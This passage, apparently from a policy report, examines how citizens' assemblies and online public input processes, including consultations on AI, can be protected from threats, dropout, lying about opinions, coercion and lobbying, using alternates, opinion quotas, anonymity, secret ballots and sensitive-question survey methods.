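1. It gives every volunteer a fraction of a seat, such as 0.3. It then adjusts the fractions over many rounds to reduce the damage from the adversary's latest pattern, and the adversary responds each time with the most damaging new pattern. The average of the fractions over all rounds comes close to the best possible answer, and the remaining gap shrinks as the number of rounds grows.
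2. It rounds the fractions at random to 0 or 1 to obtain a real panel. The rounding preserves everyone's odds, so a volunteer with 0.3 of a seat has a 30% chance of selection.

Organisers can set a lower limit α and an upper limit β on the fractions, and these also limit each volunteer's chance of selection. The method of Assos and colleagues has no such limits. Gambhir and colleagues adapted it to select whole panels for six Australian assemblies, and in all six it gave some volunteers no chance of a seat and guaranteed others one.

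Making people's chances of selection more equal makes panels much less balanced. When Gambhir and colleagues removed limits that had kept the chances nearly equal, the worst miss shrank by 30% to 80% of the quota's maximum. A draw with nearly equal chances reproduces the pool's imbalances, which quotas are meant to correct.

The algorithm kept panels closer to their intended size than the adapted method did in five of the six assemblies. In one with a target of 47, about 50 members remained on average, compared with 57 under the adapted method. As the errors in the estimates grew, the fractional panels also came to represent the quota groups better. But a real panel must have a whole number of members, and rounding reduced that gain, especially where quotas were small or tight.

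Gambhir and colleagues also varied the strength of the adversary that the algorithm prepared for and the strength of the one it then faced. Results were best when the two matched. Overestimating the adversary tended to worsen results more than underestimating it, probably because when the algorithm adds members from groups that might leave and they all stay, those groups exceed their quotas.

This finding is a weak guide for organisers who expect threats. The measure of loss treats one member too many as no better than one too few, although Assos and colleagues observe that too few is generally worse. The experiments also assumed that each member stayed or left independently of the others, so they did not test the linked departures that make threats dangerous.

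### When members leave together

Suppose an assembly has four alternates and ten members, each with a 10% chance of leaving. In one case, members leave independently, for everyday reasons. In the other, there is a 10% chance that a threat drives out all ten, and otherwise everyone stays.

| | Independent departures | One shared threat |
|---|---|---|
| Each member's chance of leaving | 10% | 10% |
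| Average number who leave | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that five or more leave | 0.16% | 10% |
| Average number of seats left empty | 0.002 | 0.6 |

Four alternates are almost always enough in the first assembly. In the second, the average number of empty seats is more than 300 times as high, even though each member is just as likely to leave as in the first. Even perfect estimates of each member's chance of leaving would therefore not reveal the difference.

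The algorithm of Assos and colleagues would choose the same alternates for both assemblies, because it simulates each member's dropout independently. But the integer program doesn't require independence, so organisers could add simulations in which a threat drives out, say, all the members who work for one company.

Organisers would have to include threats in the simulations deliberately. If threats affect one assembly in 100, about three of 300 random simulations will include one, and there is a 5% chance that none will. Three bad cases would also have little influence on an average over 300. Assos and colleagues suggest that later versions could give extra weight to the worst outcomes, which would account for intimidation better. The organisers would still have to guess how likely a threat is and whom it would reach, and existing dropout records offer little help with this.

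Gambhir and colleagues' theory allows for linked departures, but their exact method for finding the adversary's worst pattern of departures was too cumbersome to run. They therefore tested the algorithm only against an adversary who could not link departures, and its performance against a shared threat has not been measured.

A more basic limit is that the adversary in the game can raise some people's chances of leaving only by lowering other people's. Suppose a panel of 40 is drawn from a pool of 400, and every volunteer has a 10% chance of selection and a 10% chance of leaving if selected. The organisers expect to lose four members. The adversary can shift these losses from one group to another or bunch them together, but the expected number remains four. A campaign that raised every member's chance of leaving to 25% would bring it to ten. The algorithm does not prepare for this, even when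 γ is 0.15 and the adversary can raise some people's chances by 15 points. If some volunteers are likelier than others to be selected, the adversary can raise the panel's expected losses by concentrating on them, but the chances of leaving must still add up to the same total across the pool.

The guarantee for the final panel also assumes that the pattern of departures doesn't depend on who won the lottery. Someone who knows the members' names can choose which of them to threaten, and so can do more damage than the guarantee allows for. Organisers who use either algorithm to protect against intimidation should treat its reserve as a minimum.

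### Replacements who match only on paper

Even a large enough reserve restores only the traits that the organisers measured. In the 60–40 panel, threats drove out 28 of 100 members and left 36 supporters and 36 opponents, so support fell from 60% to 50%. Suppose 28 alternates fill the empty seats, nobody threatens them, and they split 60–40 like the public. They include 16.8 supporters on average, which brings support in the full panel to only 52.8%. The organisers could still truthfully report that the panel was full and met every quota for age, gender and region.

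If the threats deter alternates in the same proportions as members, the 28 replacements will split evenly and support will stay at 50%. To restore 60%, the organisers would need 24 of the 28 to be supporters.

Matching replacements by age or education helps to the extent that these traits predict opinion. In the earlier case, 90% of younger people and 30% of older people support the proposal. Because supporters leave more often, about two-thirds of those who leave are young, and replacements of the same ages include more supporters than a random group would. Support then recovers to 55.5%, which is still too low. Matching by age would usually help less than this, because few questions divide the generations so sharply.

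De Azevedo and Gölz tested how well quotas on some traits protect another trait that has none. For real assemblies, they removed the quotas for one trait at a time and calculated how often the selected panels would still have met them. The usual software for Leximin chooses among only a small share of the valid panels, and in many cases none of those panels met the removed quotas. MaxEntropy did better because it can select any valid panel, but some of the removed quotas were so hard to meet that none of 100,000 simulated panels met them. If the pool is skewed on an opinion that nobody measured, organisers can't count on the other quotas to correct the skew.

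### Quotas on opinion

One remedy is to measure opinion and set quotas based on it, as in the Wisconsin example. If the organisers know that 24 supporters and four opponents left, they can replace them with the same number of each. This restores the panel's original 60–40 split, and its members remain free to change their minds.

This requires a larger and more lopsided reserve than organisers would normally choose. If the threats deter alternates at the same rate as members, 60% of the supporters and 90% of the opponents in the reserve will be available. To fill 24 supporters' seats and four opponents' seats, the organisers need about 40 supporters and five opponents in reserve, or 45 people for 28 seats. A reserve with the panel's 60–40 split would need 67 people to include 40 supporters.

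The replacements may also hold milder views than the people they replace, just as the opponents of immigration who turned up in Finland were milder than those who stayed away. Quotas for finer categories, such as "strongly against" and "somewhat against", would reduce this problem. But every extra quota leaves fewer possible panels that meet all the quotas, and a small pool may not contain enough of the right people to form even one.

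Organisers also need to know what split to aim for. The Wisconsin quotas follow the state's known party affiliation rates, but opinions on AI have no such benchmark. A survey could supply an estimate, if frightened people answer it honestly. The pool is a poor guide because fear may already have affected who joined it. In the earlier example of 15,000 letters, a public split 60–40 produced a pool of about 525 supporters and 525 opponents. Quotas based on that pool would reproduce its even split instead of the public's 60–40.

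Party or past vote is easier to measure than opinion on the question itself, but selecting members by either one protects the panel only if it predicts who will be threatened. Party quotas would offer little protection in a dispute over AI that divided both parties.

### Volunteers who misstate their opinions

Organisers can't verify a volunteer's opinion the way they can check an age against an identity card, and quotas on opinion give people a reason to lie. Suppose organisers fill 60 seats from the pool's 525 supporters and 40 from its 525 opponents. A supporter then has an 11.4% chance of selection, and an opponent has 7.6%. An opponent who claims to be a supporter therefore raises their chance of selection by half and, if selected, takes a seat meant for a supporter.

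If 50 opponents pose as supporters, they take about five of the 60 seats for supporters, and real support on the panel is about 55%. That is still better than the 50% expected from a draw without opinion quotas. If 105 opponents lie, or one in five of them, real support falls to 50% and the quota has no benefit. Fear makes lying more effective, because when fewer supporters volunteer, anyone who claims to be one is more likely to be selected.

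Leximin, a selection rule that raises the lowest chances of selection without regard to the highest, can make matters worse. Under this rule, a volunteer who guesses which combination of traits the panel needs, and claims to have it, can become certain of a seat, as Baharav and Flanigan (2024) explain in *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition*.

Their alternative, Goldilocks, penalises extremes in both directions. In its main version it minimises

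highest chance / average chance + average chance / lowest chance

Suppose the average chance is 10%. Under Goldilocks, a draw with chances from 2% to 50% scores 5 + 5 = 10, and one with chances from 4% to 100% scores 10 + 2.5 = 12.5. Leximin selects the second draw because its lowest chance is higher, while Goldilocks selects the first, which has the lower score and in which nobody is certain of a seat. Baharav and Flanigan prove that under Goldilocks, the most a group of liars can add to one member's chance shrinks in proportion as the pool grows. De Azevedo and Gölz prove a similar kind of resistance for MaxEntropy.

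The result for Goldilocks is strongest when many volunteers share each combination of traits, but real pools with many quotas contain few people who are alike on every trait. De Azevedo and Gölz compared selection chances in 47 real assemblies. In at least half of them, some volunteer was certain or almost certain of a seat, whether the selection rule was Leximin, Goldilocks or MaxEntropy. Better selection rules therefore reduce the reward for lying about traits but can't remove it. A quota on opinion also adds a trait that anyone can claim.

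People could also lie to become alternates. Assos and colleagues warn that their algorithm chooses alternates without any randomness, so people who know which groups tend to drop out could claim to belong to them. In a threatened assembly, organisers would want supporters as alternates. An opponent who posed as a supporter and was chosen would get a seat if the threats worked, so a single campaign could both remove supporters and replace them with opponents. To make this harder, organisers could draw at random from several sets of alternates that protect the panel about equally well. Sometimes one set is better than all the others, and choosing at random would then weaken protection against dropout.

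Keeping the quotas secret would make it harder for applicants to know which false answers would help them get selected, but also harder for the public to check that the organisers had not stacked the panel. A better defence is to ask for people's opinions before they know that their answers could affect their chances, as the Finnish researchers did, although this adds another stage at which people can drop out unnoticed.

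## Hiding who took part and how they answered

Alternates can replace members after threats have worked, but organisers can also make threats harder to carry out by hiding who the members are or how each of them answered. Hiding identities protects members from strangers, but only keeping their answers secret helps against a spouse or employer who already knows they are taking part.

### Names and the press

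The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, has published good practice principles for assemblies. Under its privacy principle, organisers should protect participants from unwanted media attention and harassment, and prevent interest groups and activists from bribing or lobbying them. Small-group discussions should be private. Organisers may publish participants' names only after the process has ended and if the participants consent.

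Under a separate OECD principle on transparency, organisers should publish the agendas, the briefing documents, recordings of the people who present evidence, the method of random selection and the source of funding. The list doesn't include members' identities, so organisers can follow both principles at once. But many assemblies have named their members from the start.

In 2012, as Ireland prepared a constitutional convention, The Irish Times' *Citizens on Constitution body to have anonymity* described how assemblies elsewhere had identified their participants. In British Columbia in 2004, a newspaper printed a photograph and short description of each of the 160 members on the opening weekend, and the organisers sent similar material to local papers and radio stations. Ontario published the names, photographs and short biographies of its 103 members in 2006. The Netherlands named all 142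 of its members, and Iceland named the 950 people who took part in the first stage of its process. These assemblies all dealt with electoral or constitutional reform, which probably attracts fewer threats than abortion or immigration.

Ireland planned to let the 66 citizen members of its convention stay anonymous. Some of those selected had agreed to take part only on that condition, because they expected lobby groups to "bombard" them. This is direct evidence that publishing names can keep people from joining, although the convention's spokesman did not say how many had set that condition. But the convention streamed its full sessions online, so anyone who spoke there gave up their anonymity.

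The anonymity does not seem to have lasted. In 2016 the Irish government said that the next assembly would follow the convention's format and put members' names on its website, according to The Journal. Readers of that news site were almost evenly divided, with 2,689 in favour of anonymity and 2,663 against.

That next assembly considered abortion first. Its list of members for the inaugural meeting, dated 15 October (Citizens' Assembly, 2016), gives each person's name and county. A later Citizens' Assembly list names 152 current and former members for 99 seats, so people who withdrew stayed on the public record. In the rules set out in *About the 2016–2018 Citizens' Assembly*, the assembly promised to keep all other personal details in the strictest confidence. Members agreed not to give interviews or comment in public, including on social media, while the assembly was considering a topic.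 The assembly streamed its full sessions but closed its private ones to observers.

The same rules barred any person or organisation that contacted a member to influence their views. This gives a charity or church that may want to address or attend the assembly a good reason to comply, but it doesn't deter an anonymous harasser. Ireland kept the arrangement in 2020, when the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality's *Key Principles, Rules and Procedures* again provided for publishing members' names and general areas, and barred members from commenting to the media without the chair's agreement. By 2023 the wording had changed, and the Citizens' Assembly on Drugs Use's *Guiding Principles* entitled members to "privacy and confidentiality" while they were taking part.

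By contrast, the co-chairs of France's 2019–20 climate convention urged its 150 members to talk to the media about their experience and called them ambassadors for the convention, according to *Les frontières négociées des assemblées citoyennes* (Gaborit, Jeanpierre and Rozencwajg, 2022). The organisers asked members not to reveal proposals still under discussion. Two national titles, *La Croix* and *L'Obs*, followed individual members and published their impressions after each session, and regional newspapers profiled members from their areas. By the end, about 50 members had active social media accounts.

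Outsiders found the convention's members easily. In January 2020, climate activists gathered near the building where the convention met, and a few went into the hotel where the members were staying. The activists were friendly and wanted to promote a carbon quota for air travel, but a member of the convention's governance committee eventually asked some groups to stop trying to influence the participants. A hostile group could have entered the same hotel. DemocracyNext, which publishes a guide to running assemblies, recommends housing members together so that they get to know one another, but this also makes them easier to find.

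Publicity also had a less obvious drawback. Gaborit and colleagues found that the members most active outside the convention were often those who spoke most inside it. They suggest that confidence and free time partly explain this. If speaking to reporters also becomes part of a member's role, people who fear exposure have one more reason to decline it.

Spain kept the members of its climate assembly anonymous. MITECO (2022), the environment ministry, gives the members' protection as a reason and says that the assembly held five of its six sessions online. France's convention on the end of life was more cautious than its climate convention, at least formally. The CESE, the council that ran it, published *Discours de Marianne et Jean-Michel, membres de la Convention* (2023) on its site with only the first names of the two members who presented the report to the president. A later record from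 the Assemblée nationale gives a member's full name. A member who wants to defend the recommendations in public usually has to give up anonymity, which is a good reason to let each member decide whether to stay anonymous, and to let them decide late.

A member who refuses to be named may still be easy to identify. Suppose 37 of 40 members agree to appear on the final list. Anyone with the published breakdown of the panel can subtract the 37 and learn the age group, gender and region of the other three. Patrick Fournier, a political scientist quoted by The Irish Times, said in 2012 that anonymity loses much of its effect once some members are happy to be identified.

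Nobody has compared harassment in named and anonymous assemblies, so we don't know how much anonymity reduces it. Organisers who hide names are relying on a reasonable guess that strangers are less likely to harass people they can't identify, and on evidence that some people will refuse to take part unless they are anonymous.

### Anonymous juries

Courts have much longer experience with hiding the names of people chosen by lot. In 1977, a federal judge in New York withheld the names and addresses of the jurors from everyone in court, including the lawyers, at the trial of the drug dealer Leroy Barnes. An appeals court upheld this in *United States v. Barnes* (1979). Later rulings, such as *United States v. Paccione* (1991), require the judge to have a strong reason to believe that the jury needs protection and to take reasonable precautions to limit any harm to the defendant.

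The main objection to anonymous juries is that jurors may take the secrecy as a sign that the defendant is dangerous. Judges therefore often give a neutral reason, such as protecting jurors from reporters. Assembly organisers face a milder version of this problem. If they announce that everyone's name is secret because of possible threats, they may frighten people who had not thought about threats. Making anonymity standard for assemblies on every topic would avoid sending that signal.

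Anonymity may also change what people decide, as well as whether they feel safe. Hazelwood and Brigham (1998), in *The Effects of Juror Anonymity on Jury Verdicts*, ran mock trials with students and found signs that anonymous juries chose harsher punishments. This is weak evidence about assemblies, whose members usually have weeks to think and no defendant in front of them.

Anonymity also does little to stop a member who wants to sell their vote, even though it makes it hard for an attacker to reach members. In the 1987 trial of the New York mafia boss John Gotti, the court kept the jurors' names secret, but one juror made contact through an acquaintance with ties to organised crime and sold his vote for $60,000.

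The most useful lesson from the courts is that people can be checked for bias without being identified. Lawyers can question anonymous jurors about their work, families and opinions, and can object to those who seem partial. Assembly organisers could similarly publish a profile of each panel member without a name, as long as the profile is too vague to identify them.

Organisers can easily publish enough detail to identify members. Suppose they list the gender, age band and region of each of 40 members, using two genders, four age bands and five regions. There are 40 possible combinations, and if members fall into them at random, about 15 members will have a combination that nobody else shares. A neighbour who hears that one of them has joined the assembly can find that person's entry in the list. Publishing only separate totals for each trait reveals much less.

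Quotations create the same risk. Safe Researcher Training's *Guidelines for Local Organisers Part 1*, written for local climate assemblies, gives an invented example in which a report attributes criticism of a mayor to a 32-year-old female ex-councillor from Newtown. The guide changes the description to an ex-councillor from Mid-Wales in her thirties and replaces the name of her campaign group with a general description. It points out that even a vague quotation can cause harm, because local politicians might guess wrong and punish someone who never spoke. It also warns that participants may misjudge which details identify them. An online process that publishes people's written reasons alongside their country and age has to make the same kinds of edits, possibly thousands of times.

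### Who checks a secret panel

The case for naming members is that outsiders can't otherwise check that they are real people, form a balanced group and have no conflicts of interest. Ken Carty, the academic adviser to British Columbia's assembly, told The Irish Times that members had taken on a public role and the public was entitled to know who they were. He also thought that an assembly gains much of its legitimacy when voters can see that its members are people like themselves. Two incidents in Ireland tested the argument about outside checks.

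In October 2016, the Pro Life Campaign, an anti-abortion group, complained that a member of the Citizens' Assembly had expressed pro-choice views on social media. The chair said she was investigating, according to the Irish Examiner's *Citizens' assembly mired in abortion quagmire*. The member then told the organisers he had belonged to a pro-choice group, and they replaced him, as The Irish Times' *Citizens' Assembly member replaced over role with pro-choice group* reports. The polling company had twice asked all potential members whether they had campaigned on the assembly's topics, but its screening had missed him.

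The two sides describe the episode very differently. The Irish Catholic's *Inclusion of abortion campaigner on Citizens' Assembly criticised* quotes the Pro Life Campaign's claim that the man had tweeted about being a member and about his plans to politicise the process. Abortion Rights Campaign's *Membership of volunteer organisation should not exclude citizens from Citizens' Assembly* blames lobby groups for a campaign to have him removed and calls the pressure on him excessive. Both accounts could be true. A pressure group found a breach of the rules that the organisers had missed, and it did so by looking into an ordinary member's past. If the man announced his own selection, a secret membership list would not have prevented this.

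The second incident was more serious. In January 2018, seven new members took part in a weekend on how Ireland holds referendums. Their recruiter was supposed to find people by knocking on doors, but had instead phoned people suggested by friends and family. The secretariat discovered this through its own random check, according to a statement from the Citizens' Assembly. The polling company carried out a full audit and traced the problem to one recruiter, and the assembly published the audit. The Pro Life Campaign's demand for a full audit, reported in the Irish Examiner's *Pro Life Campaign calls for full audit of Citizen's Assembly recruitment process*, came after the assembly had made the breach public.

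Publishing members' names and counties had not helped the assembly, because those details do not show that someone is a friend of the recruiter's cousin. An auditor with access to the recruitment records could find that out without publishing anything about the members. Organisers can therefore keep names from the public and still have the panel checked, provided the auditor is independent and reports any failures. The OECD's principles already call for a coordinating team at arm's length from the sponsor. If only that team and the auditor hold the names, the sponsor's staff can't pressure anyone either. However, the public has to trust the auditor, and people who already distrust the sponsor may not.

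The same incident shows a drawback of secret voting. Because the assembly voted by secret ballot, nobody could identify the seven votes and subtract them. The chair concluded that the majority view could no longer be determined on four questions, two of which had passed with 51% and 52%.

Another objection to anonymity is that people behave worse when nobody knows who they are. Revealing Reality's *Abuse and anonymity* (2022), a report for the UK government, combined a review of earlier research with interviews with experts and 23 social media users, including victims and perpetrators of abuse. Several large studies had linked anonymity to abuse, but many used loose definitions or ignored how severe the abuse was. Some perpetrators wanted to be identifiable because their posts brought them status. Others became anonymous only after platforms banned their real-name accounts. South Korea tried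 to reduce online anonymity, found little effect and reversed the policy.

Revealing Reality concluded that anonymity can make abuse easier but is not its main or only cause. The study had too few interviews to measure the size of the effect. Its most useful idea for organisers is that anonymity comes in degrees. A person can be unknown to other users but known to the platform, and most people who valued anonymity would have accepted that. An assembly member whose name only the organisers know is in the same position. The organisers can warn or remove a member who abuses others, and members who sit at a table together can see one another anyway. The risk that anonymity makes abuse easier applies more to online exercises in which strangers read each other's text.

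The finding also suggests that organisers can expect only limited results from pursuing attackers, because much of the abuse that victims described came from throwaway accounts, which a person can replace within minutes. Making such accounts harder to create might help, but only the platforms can do that.

### Secret ballots

A secret ballot protects members even from people who know they are taking part. For this to work, members must mark the paper alone and leave with no proof of what they marked. If they could take home a copy of their ballot, a threatening employer would ask to see it.

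In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) measured how much difference a secret ballot can make. Until 1958, Chile's political parties printed their own ballots, so a landowner could see which one a farm worker picked up. Chile then introduced a single official ballot. Before the reform, right-wing parties did better in places where more people worked and lived on large estates, but that advantage disappeared afterwards. The workers had been voting all along, so turnout figures alone would not have revealed the pressure on them.

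Irish assemblies use secret ballots, which the chair oversees with the help of at least two members. DemocracyNext's guide suggests that a show of hands is enough for the final vote. A show of hands is quicker and may do no harm when members trust each other and the topic is uncontroversial. But it also lets members see how others voted, and in an assembly under threat, some may want to tell outsiders.

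A secret ballot hides less in a small group than in a national election. If all 29 panel members vote yes, everyone knows how each of them voted. An attacker who threatens the whole panel doesn't need to know who voted which way, because the total shows whether the threat worked. Live counts can also reveal individual votes. If the running total on the screen in Snohomish County changed with every vote, someone watching a neighbour's phone could match the tap to the change. Showing the result only after everyone has voted prevents this and has no drawback.

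A phone screenshot also makes it easy to prove how someone voted. The rules of Ireland's gender equality assembly asked members not to use mobile devices during sessions. Applying the same rule to the final vote would stop members from photographing their ballots, whether by choice or because somebody told them to.

Members who vote from home have no voting booth to shield them. Software can hide a member's vote from the organisers and other members, but it can't detect a partner or employer who watches the screen, or who takes the phone and votes. The gender equality assembly had to move online in 2020, and a note in its rules says that some of them assume meetings in person. The CESE's *Règlement intérieur* (2026), which governs the council's own members, says that remote sittings must keep votes anonymous where anonymity is required. Any rule of this kind covers the voting system but not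 what happens in the member's home.

Most online public input processes collect every response without supervision, so they can't ensure that people answer in private. The random identifiers in Anthropic's exercise with CIP would have protected participants if the data had leaked, but a housemate could have read every vote as it was cast. Few people would bother to watch someone answer a single anonymous survey about a chatbot. But if an online vote could slow down a large company, its managers might well ask employees to take part where someone could see them.

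### Votes that nobody can prove

Cryptographers have worked on this problem for internet elections. A voting system is *receipt-free* if voters cannot prove how they voted, even if they want to, which makes votes hard to sell. *Coercion resistance*, a stronger property, means that someone who gives a voter orders can't tell whether the voter obeyed, even when the order is to abstain, vote at random or hand over the voting code.

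Juels, Catalano and Jakobsson (2005) gave the standard definition in *Coercion-Resistant Electronic Elections*, along with a system that meets it. In outline, it works like this:

1. Each voter privately receives a secret code when they register. They can also invent fake codes that look exactly like real ones.
2. When someone is watching or giving orders, the voter uses a fake code. The system accepts the vote and responds just as it would to a real one.
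3. Later, in a private moment, the voter casts the vote they want with the real code.
4. Before counting, several authorities shuffle the encrypted votes so that nobody can trace them. They then compare the codes with the list of real ones, without decrypting them, and discard votes with fake codes. Only then do they open the remaining votes.

Anyone can use the published, encrypted records to check that the authorities counted correctly. A voter who is forced to reveal their code can give a fake one.

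Voters need privacy twice, once to receive the code and once to use it. An abusive partner who controls the only phone in the house may never allow the second. If a nervous voter mistypes the real code, the system discards the vote without warning, because an error message would also show anyone watching that the code was wrong.

Small groups add a difficulty. Suppose an employer forces one of 29 members to vote on a supervised screen. If the published record shows that the authorities discarded no votes, the employer knows the member used the real code. A fake vote is safe only if other fake votes could explain the number discarded, so the organisers would have to add fake votes of their own.

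Estonia, which allows internet voting in national elections, uses a simpler method. People can vote online as often as they like during the voting period, and only the last vote counts. A paper vote overrides any online vote. This protects voters from someone who watches them vote once and leaves, but not from someone who waits until just before the deadline or checks that they stay at home.

For an assembly of 40, bringing everyone into one building for the final vote and providing a private booth is easier than using coercion-resistant software. Spain's climate assembly held five sessions online and its last in person, which would allow such a vote. The software makes more sense for a global process whose participants can't travel, and only if the decision is important enough for someone to coerce voters.

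### Randomised response

Votes can be secret from everyone except the people who hold the data. A participant who fears the sponsor, or a government that might seize the sponsor's files, needs their answers hidden from those people too. In 1965, the statistician Stanley Warner proposed *randomised response*, a method in which even the researcher doesn't know what a person's answer means.

Suppose an organiser wants to know how many people support a contested principle. Each participant privately spins a wheel that lands on "I support this principle" with probability p and on "I do not support this principle" otherwise. The participant answers only "true" or "false" and never reveals which statement came up, so a "true" could come from someone who supports the principle or someone who doesn't.

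The organiser can still work out the overall level of support. If π is the true share of supporters, the expected share of "true" answers is

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

With p = 0.75 and true support of 60%, this is 0.45 + 0.10 = 0.55. Turning the formula round gives the estimate

π = (λ − (1 − p)) / (2p − 1)

which here is (0.55 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 0.60.

The cost is extra chance error. The variance of the estimate with n respondents is

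π(1 − π)/n + p(1 − p) / (n(2p − 1)²)

The first term, 0.24/n, is the ordinary sampling variance of a direct question. The second, 0.75/n, comes from the wheel and is about three times as large. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error rises from about 1.5 points to 3.1. To get back to 1.5 points, the organiser would need more than 4,100 respondents.

Organisers can protect respondents better by moving p closer to one half, but the estimate then quickly becomes less precise. The table assumes that 60% support the principle.

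| Value of p | Standard error with 1,000 respondents | Error from the wheel alone in a panel of 40 | Chance that a person who answers "true" is a supporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (direct question) | 1.5 points | 0 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 2.0 points | 6 points | 93% |
| 0.75 | 3.1 points | 14 points | 82% |
| 0.6 | 7.9 points | 39 points | 69% |

At p = 0.75, an answer of "true" raises the chance that someone is a supporter from 60% to 82%. The person can still deny it, but a vindictive employer might consider 82% enough to act on.

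The method is too imprecise for assembly votes. A direct vote by a panel of 40 has no sampling error, because every member answers. Using the wheel adds an error of about 14 points. If 24 of the 40 members support a recommendation, the estimate has a nearly 20% chance of showing a majority against it and an 11% chance of showing a tie. Under an 80% threshold like the one in Snohomish, the wheel's random error would often determine which recommendations passed.

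The protection also weakens when people answer many related questions, as participants in a public input process do. Suppose ten statements all depend on the same underlying view, and the participant spins the wheel for each. An analyst who goes by the majority of the ten answers will classify the person correctly 92% of the time. Anthropic's participants cast about 38 votes each, so organisers would need to save randomised response for a few sensitive statements and ask about the others directly.

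The method also does not stop coercion, because someone can order a participant to ignore the wheel and always give the answer that counts against the principle. Participants who are not coerced may ignore the wheel too. For example, a supporter whose wheel lands on the first statement may dislike saying "true" to it, even though that answer does not prove what they think.

Evidence is mixed on whether randomised response makes people answer more honestly. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2016), in *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, tested several methods after a 2011 referendum on abortion in Mississippi, where the official result was known. Direct questions seriously underestimated the vote against the anti-abortion measure, and randomised response was among the most accurate methods. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More Is Not Always Better*,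 had online workers play dice games in which the researchers could detect cheating, then asked them whether they had cheated. Variants of randomised response did no better than a direct question, and one variant misclassified honest players as cheats. People who distrust a survey may also distrust its method of randomising answers, particularly when software does it.

### List experiments

In a *list experiment*, the researcher divides participants at random into two groups. One group sees, say, four harmless statements about AI, and the other sees the same four plus a sensitive one. Each person reports only how many statements they agree with, not which ones. If the first group agrees with 2.1 statements on average and the second with 2.7, about 60% of people agree with the sensitive statement.

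Anyone who agrees with all five statements, or with none, loses this protection because the number they give reveals their answer to each one. Researchers therefore choose harmless statements so that few people will agree with all or none of them.

List experiments are even less precise than randomised response. If the number of harmless statements that people accept has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error with 1,000 respondents is about 6.7 points, and reducing it to 3 points would take about 5,000 respondents. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) combined 30 years of list experiments and found that people's direct answers were typically off by less than 10 points, and in some subjects by almost nothing. A list experiment with 1,000 people would usually fail to detect an error of that size.

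Larger gaps might appear where a government punishes dissent, but the results there are hard to interpret. In early 2015, Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues tested whether Russians were lying to pollsters about Vladimir Putin. They estimated his support at about 80%, within 10 points of what people said when asked directly, and concluded that most of it was genuine (*Is Putin's Popularity Real?*, 2017).

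The same team repeated the exercise between late 2020 and mid-2022 and reported the results in *Is Putin's Popularity (Still) Real?* (2023). Taken at face value, the new estimates put Putin's support 10 to 20 points below the polls. But the team also ran lists with items that people had no reason to lie about, and those estimates were too low as well. People seem to undercount when a list gets longer. This error, called *artificial deflation*, can create the same gap as fear, and the team could not tell how much each contributed.

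Carter, Carter and Schick (2024) found a much wider gap in China in *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* More than 90% of respondents supported the Communist Party when asked directly, but list experiments put support between 50% and 70%. Undercounting may explain some of the gap, but it would have to be unusually severe to explain all of it, so fear probably explains a good part. The researchers regard even the list estimates as an upper limit on support, because some people may not trust a list either.

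A sponsor could use the same comparison to look for self-censorship by asking one random group about a contested principle directly and two others through lists. The sponsor should also include a harmless item to check for undercounting. The method gives only group totals, so it can't be used in a process like Polis, which needs each person's votes to find the opinion groups. It also needs far more people than sponsors have recruited so far. OpenAI's exercise averaged only about 37 participants per country outside the United States. A list experiment with 37 people has a standard error of about 35 percentage points, so it could miss even a gap as wide as the one in China.

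## Pressure and persuasion on the people who stay

A secret ballot hides a member's vote from an employer, but a lobbyist, a forceful member at the same table or a chatbot may already have shaped the opinion behind it. This can happen without anyone dropping out, so full attendance does not show that members formed their views freely.

Assemblies are supposed to change minds, so a change of opinion isn't a fault in itself. A change counts as *learning* if people move because of accurate information and reasons they were free to reject, and as *steering* if they move because someone slanted what they heard or because disagreeing had become uncomfortable. *Change for the Better*, a paper on deliberation and opinion change, points out that this difference matters to the case for deliberation, because discussion makes inequality worse if social power or conformity causes the changes.

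### Lobbying during and after France's climate convention

The 150 members of France's climate convention had nine months to propose ways of cutting the country's emissions by at least 40% from 1990 levels by 2030. President Emmanuel Macron promised to send their proposals "without filter" to a referendum, parliament or the government, which gave lobbyists a strong reason to approach the members.

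The organisers encouraged members to meet businesses, unions and politicians between sessions, according to *"Co-construction" in deliberative democracy* (2022) by Giraudet, Apouey and colleagues, who observed the convention as part of a team of 30 researchers. Members did not use most of the roughly 3,400 suggestions the public sent through the official website, mainly because they already had too much to read. They sometimes mentioned contributions from organisations they recognised, which gave organised groups an advantage over ordinary citizens. From the sixth session, two months after the climate activists had entered the members' hotel, the governance committee kept group discussions and drafting confidential to protect the text from outside influence.

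Industry seems to have paid little attention to France's Citizens' Climate Convention at first. *Who's after the French "Citizens' Climate Convention"?* (Verheecke and Petitjean, 2021), written by two critics of corporate lobbying, describes how the car, aviation, agrochemical and advertising industries began a major campaign once the proposals came out in June 2020. The aviation industry widely spread figures from an unpublished study by the civil aviation authority, which estimated that a green tax on air fares would cost €3 billion and eliminate 70,000 jobs. The government's bill dropped some proposals and made others narrower, later or voluntary. France's lobbying register had only partial information about the campaign at that point, so we can't tell how much of the weakening the campaign caused.

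The campaign came too late to change the members' votes, but the prospect of a public fight may have affected one of those votes. The members could ask for referendums on their measures, but 60% to 80% voted against doing so for their technical proposals. Giraudet and colleagues report that many members were anxious about having to campaign in public, which they had not agreed to do when they joined. Others thought that voters would be less well informed than the members, or would use a referendum to pass judgement on Macron.

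The next assembly may face more pressure while it is still meeting, because companies have now seen what happens when they wait. Its members will also know that industry representatives portrayed the last assembly's members as ignorant and manipulated, and that a journalist close to the car industry compared their proposals on large cars to the yellow star that the Nazis forced Jews to wear.

### Pressure from other members

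A rise in France's carbon tax helped set off the Yellow Vest protests, which led to the convention. In the first session, 72 of the 136 members who answered a survey supported raising the tax to limit emissions. In the second, a few members angrily interrupted a panel of economists, saying they were not there to make up for the government's failures on the tax. The subject never came up again. In the last session, 57% of those voting wanted a five-year moratorium before any discussion of an increase, and 28% opposed the moratorium.

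Giraudet and colleagues take this as a sign of the members' independence, because they removed a topic the organisers had put on the agenda. But a few people ended a discussion of something that about half the group had supported. Some members may have been persuaded, while others may have learned that the subject was unpleasant to raise. The two votes were on different questions and had different numbers of voters, so we can't tell from them which effect was larger.

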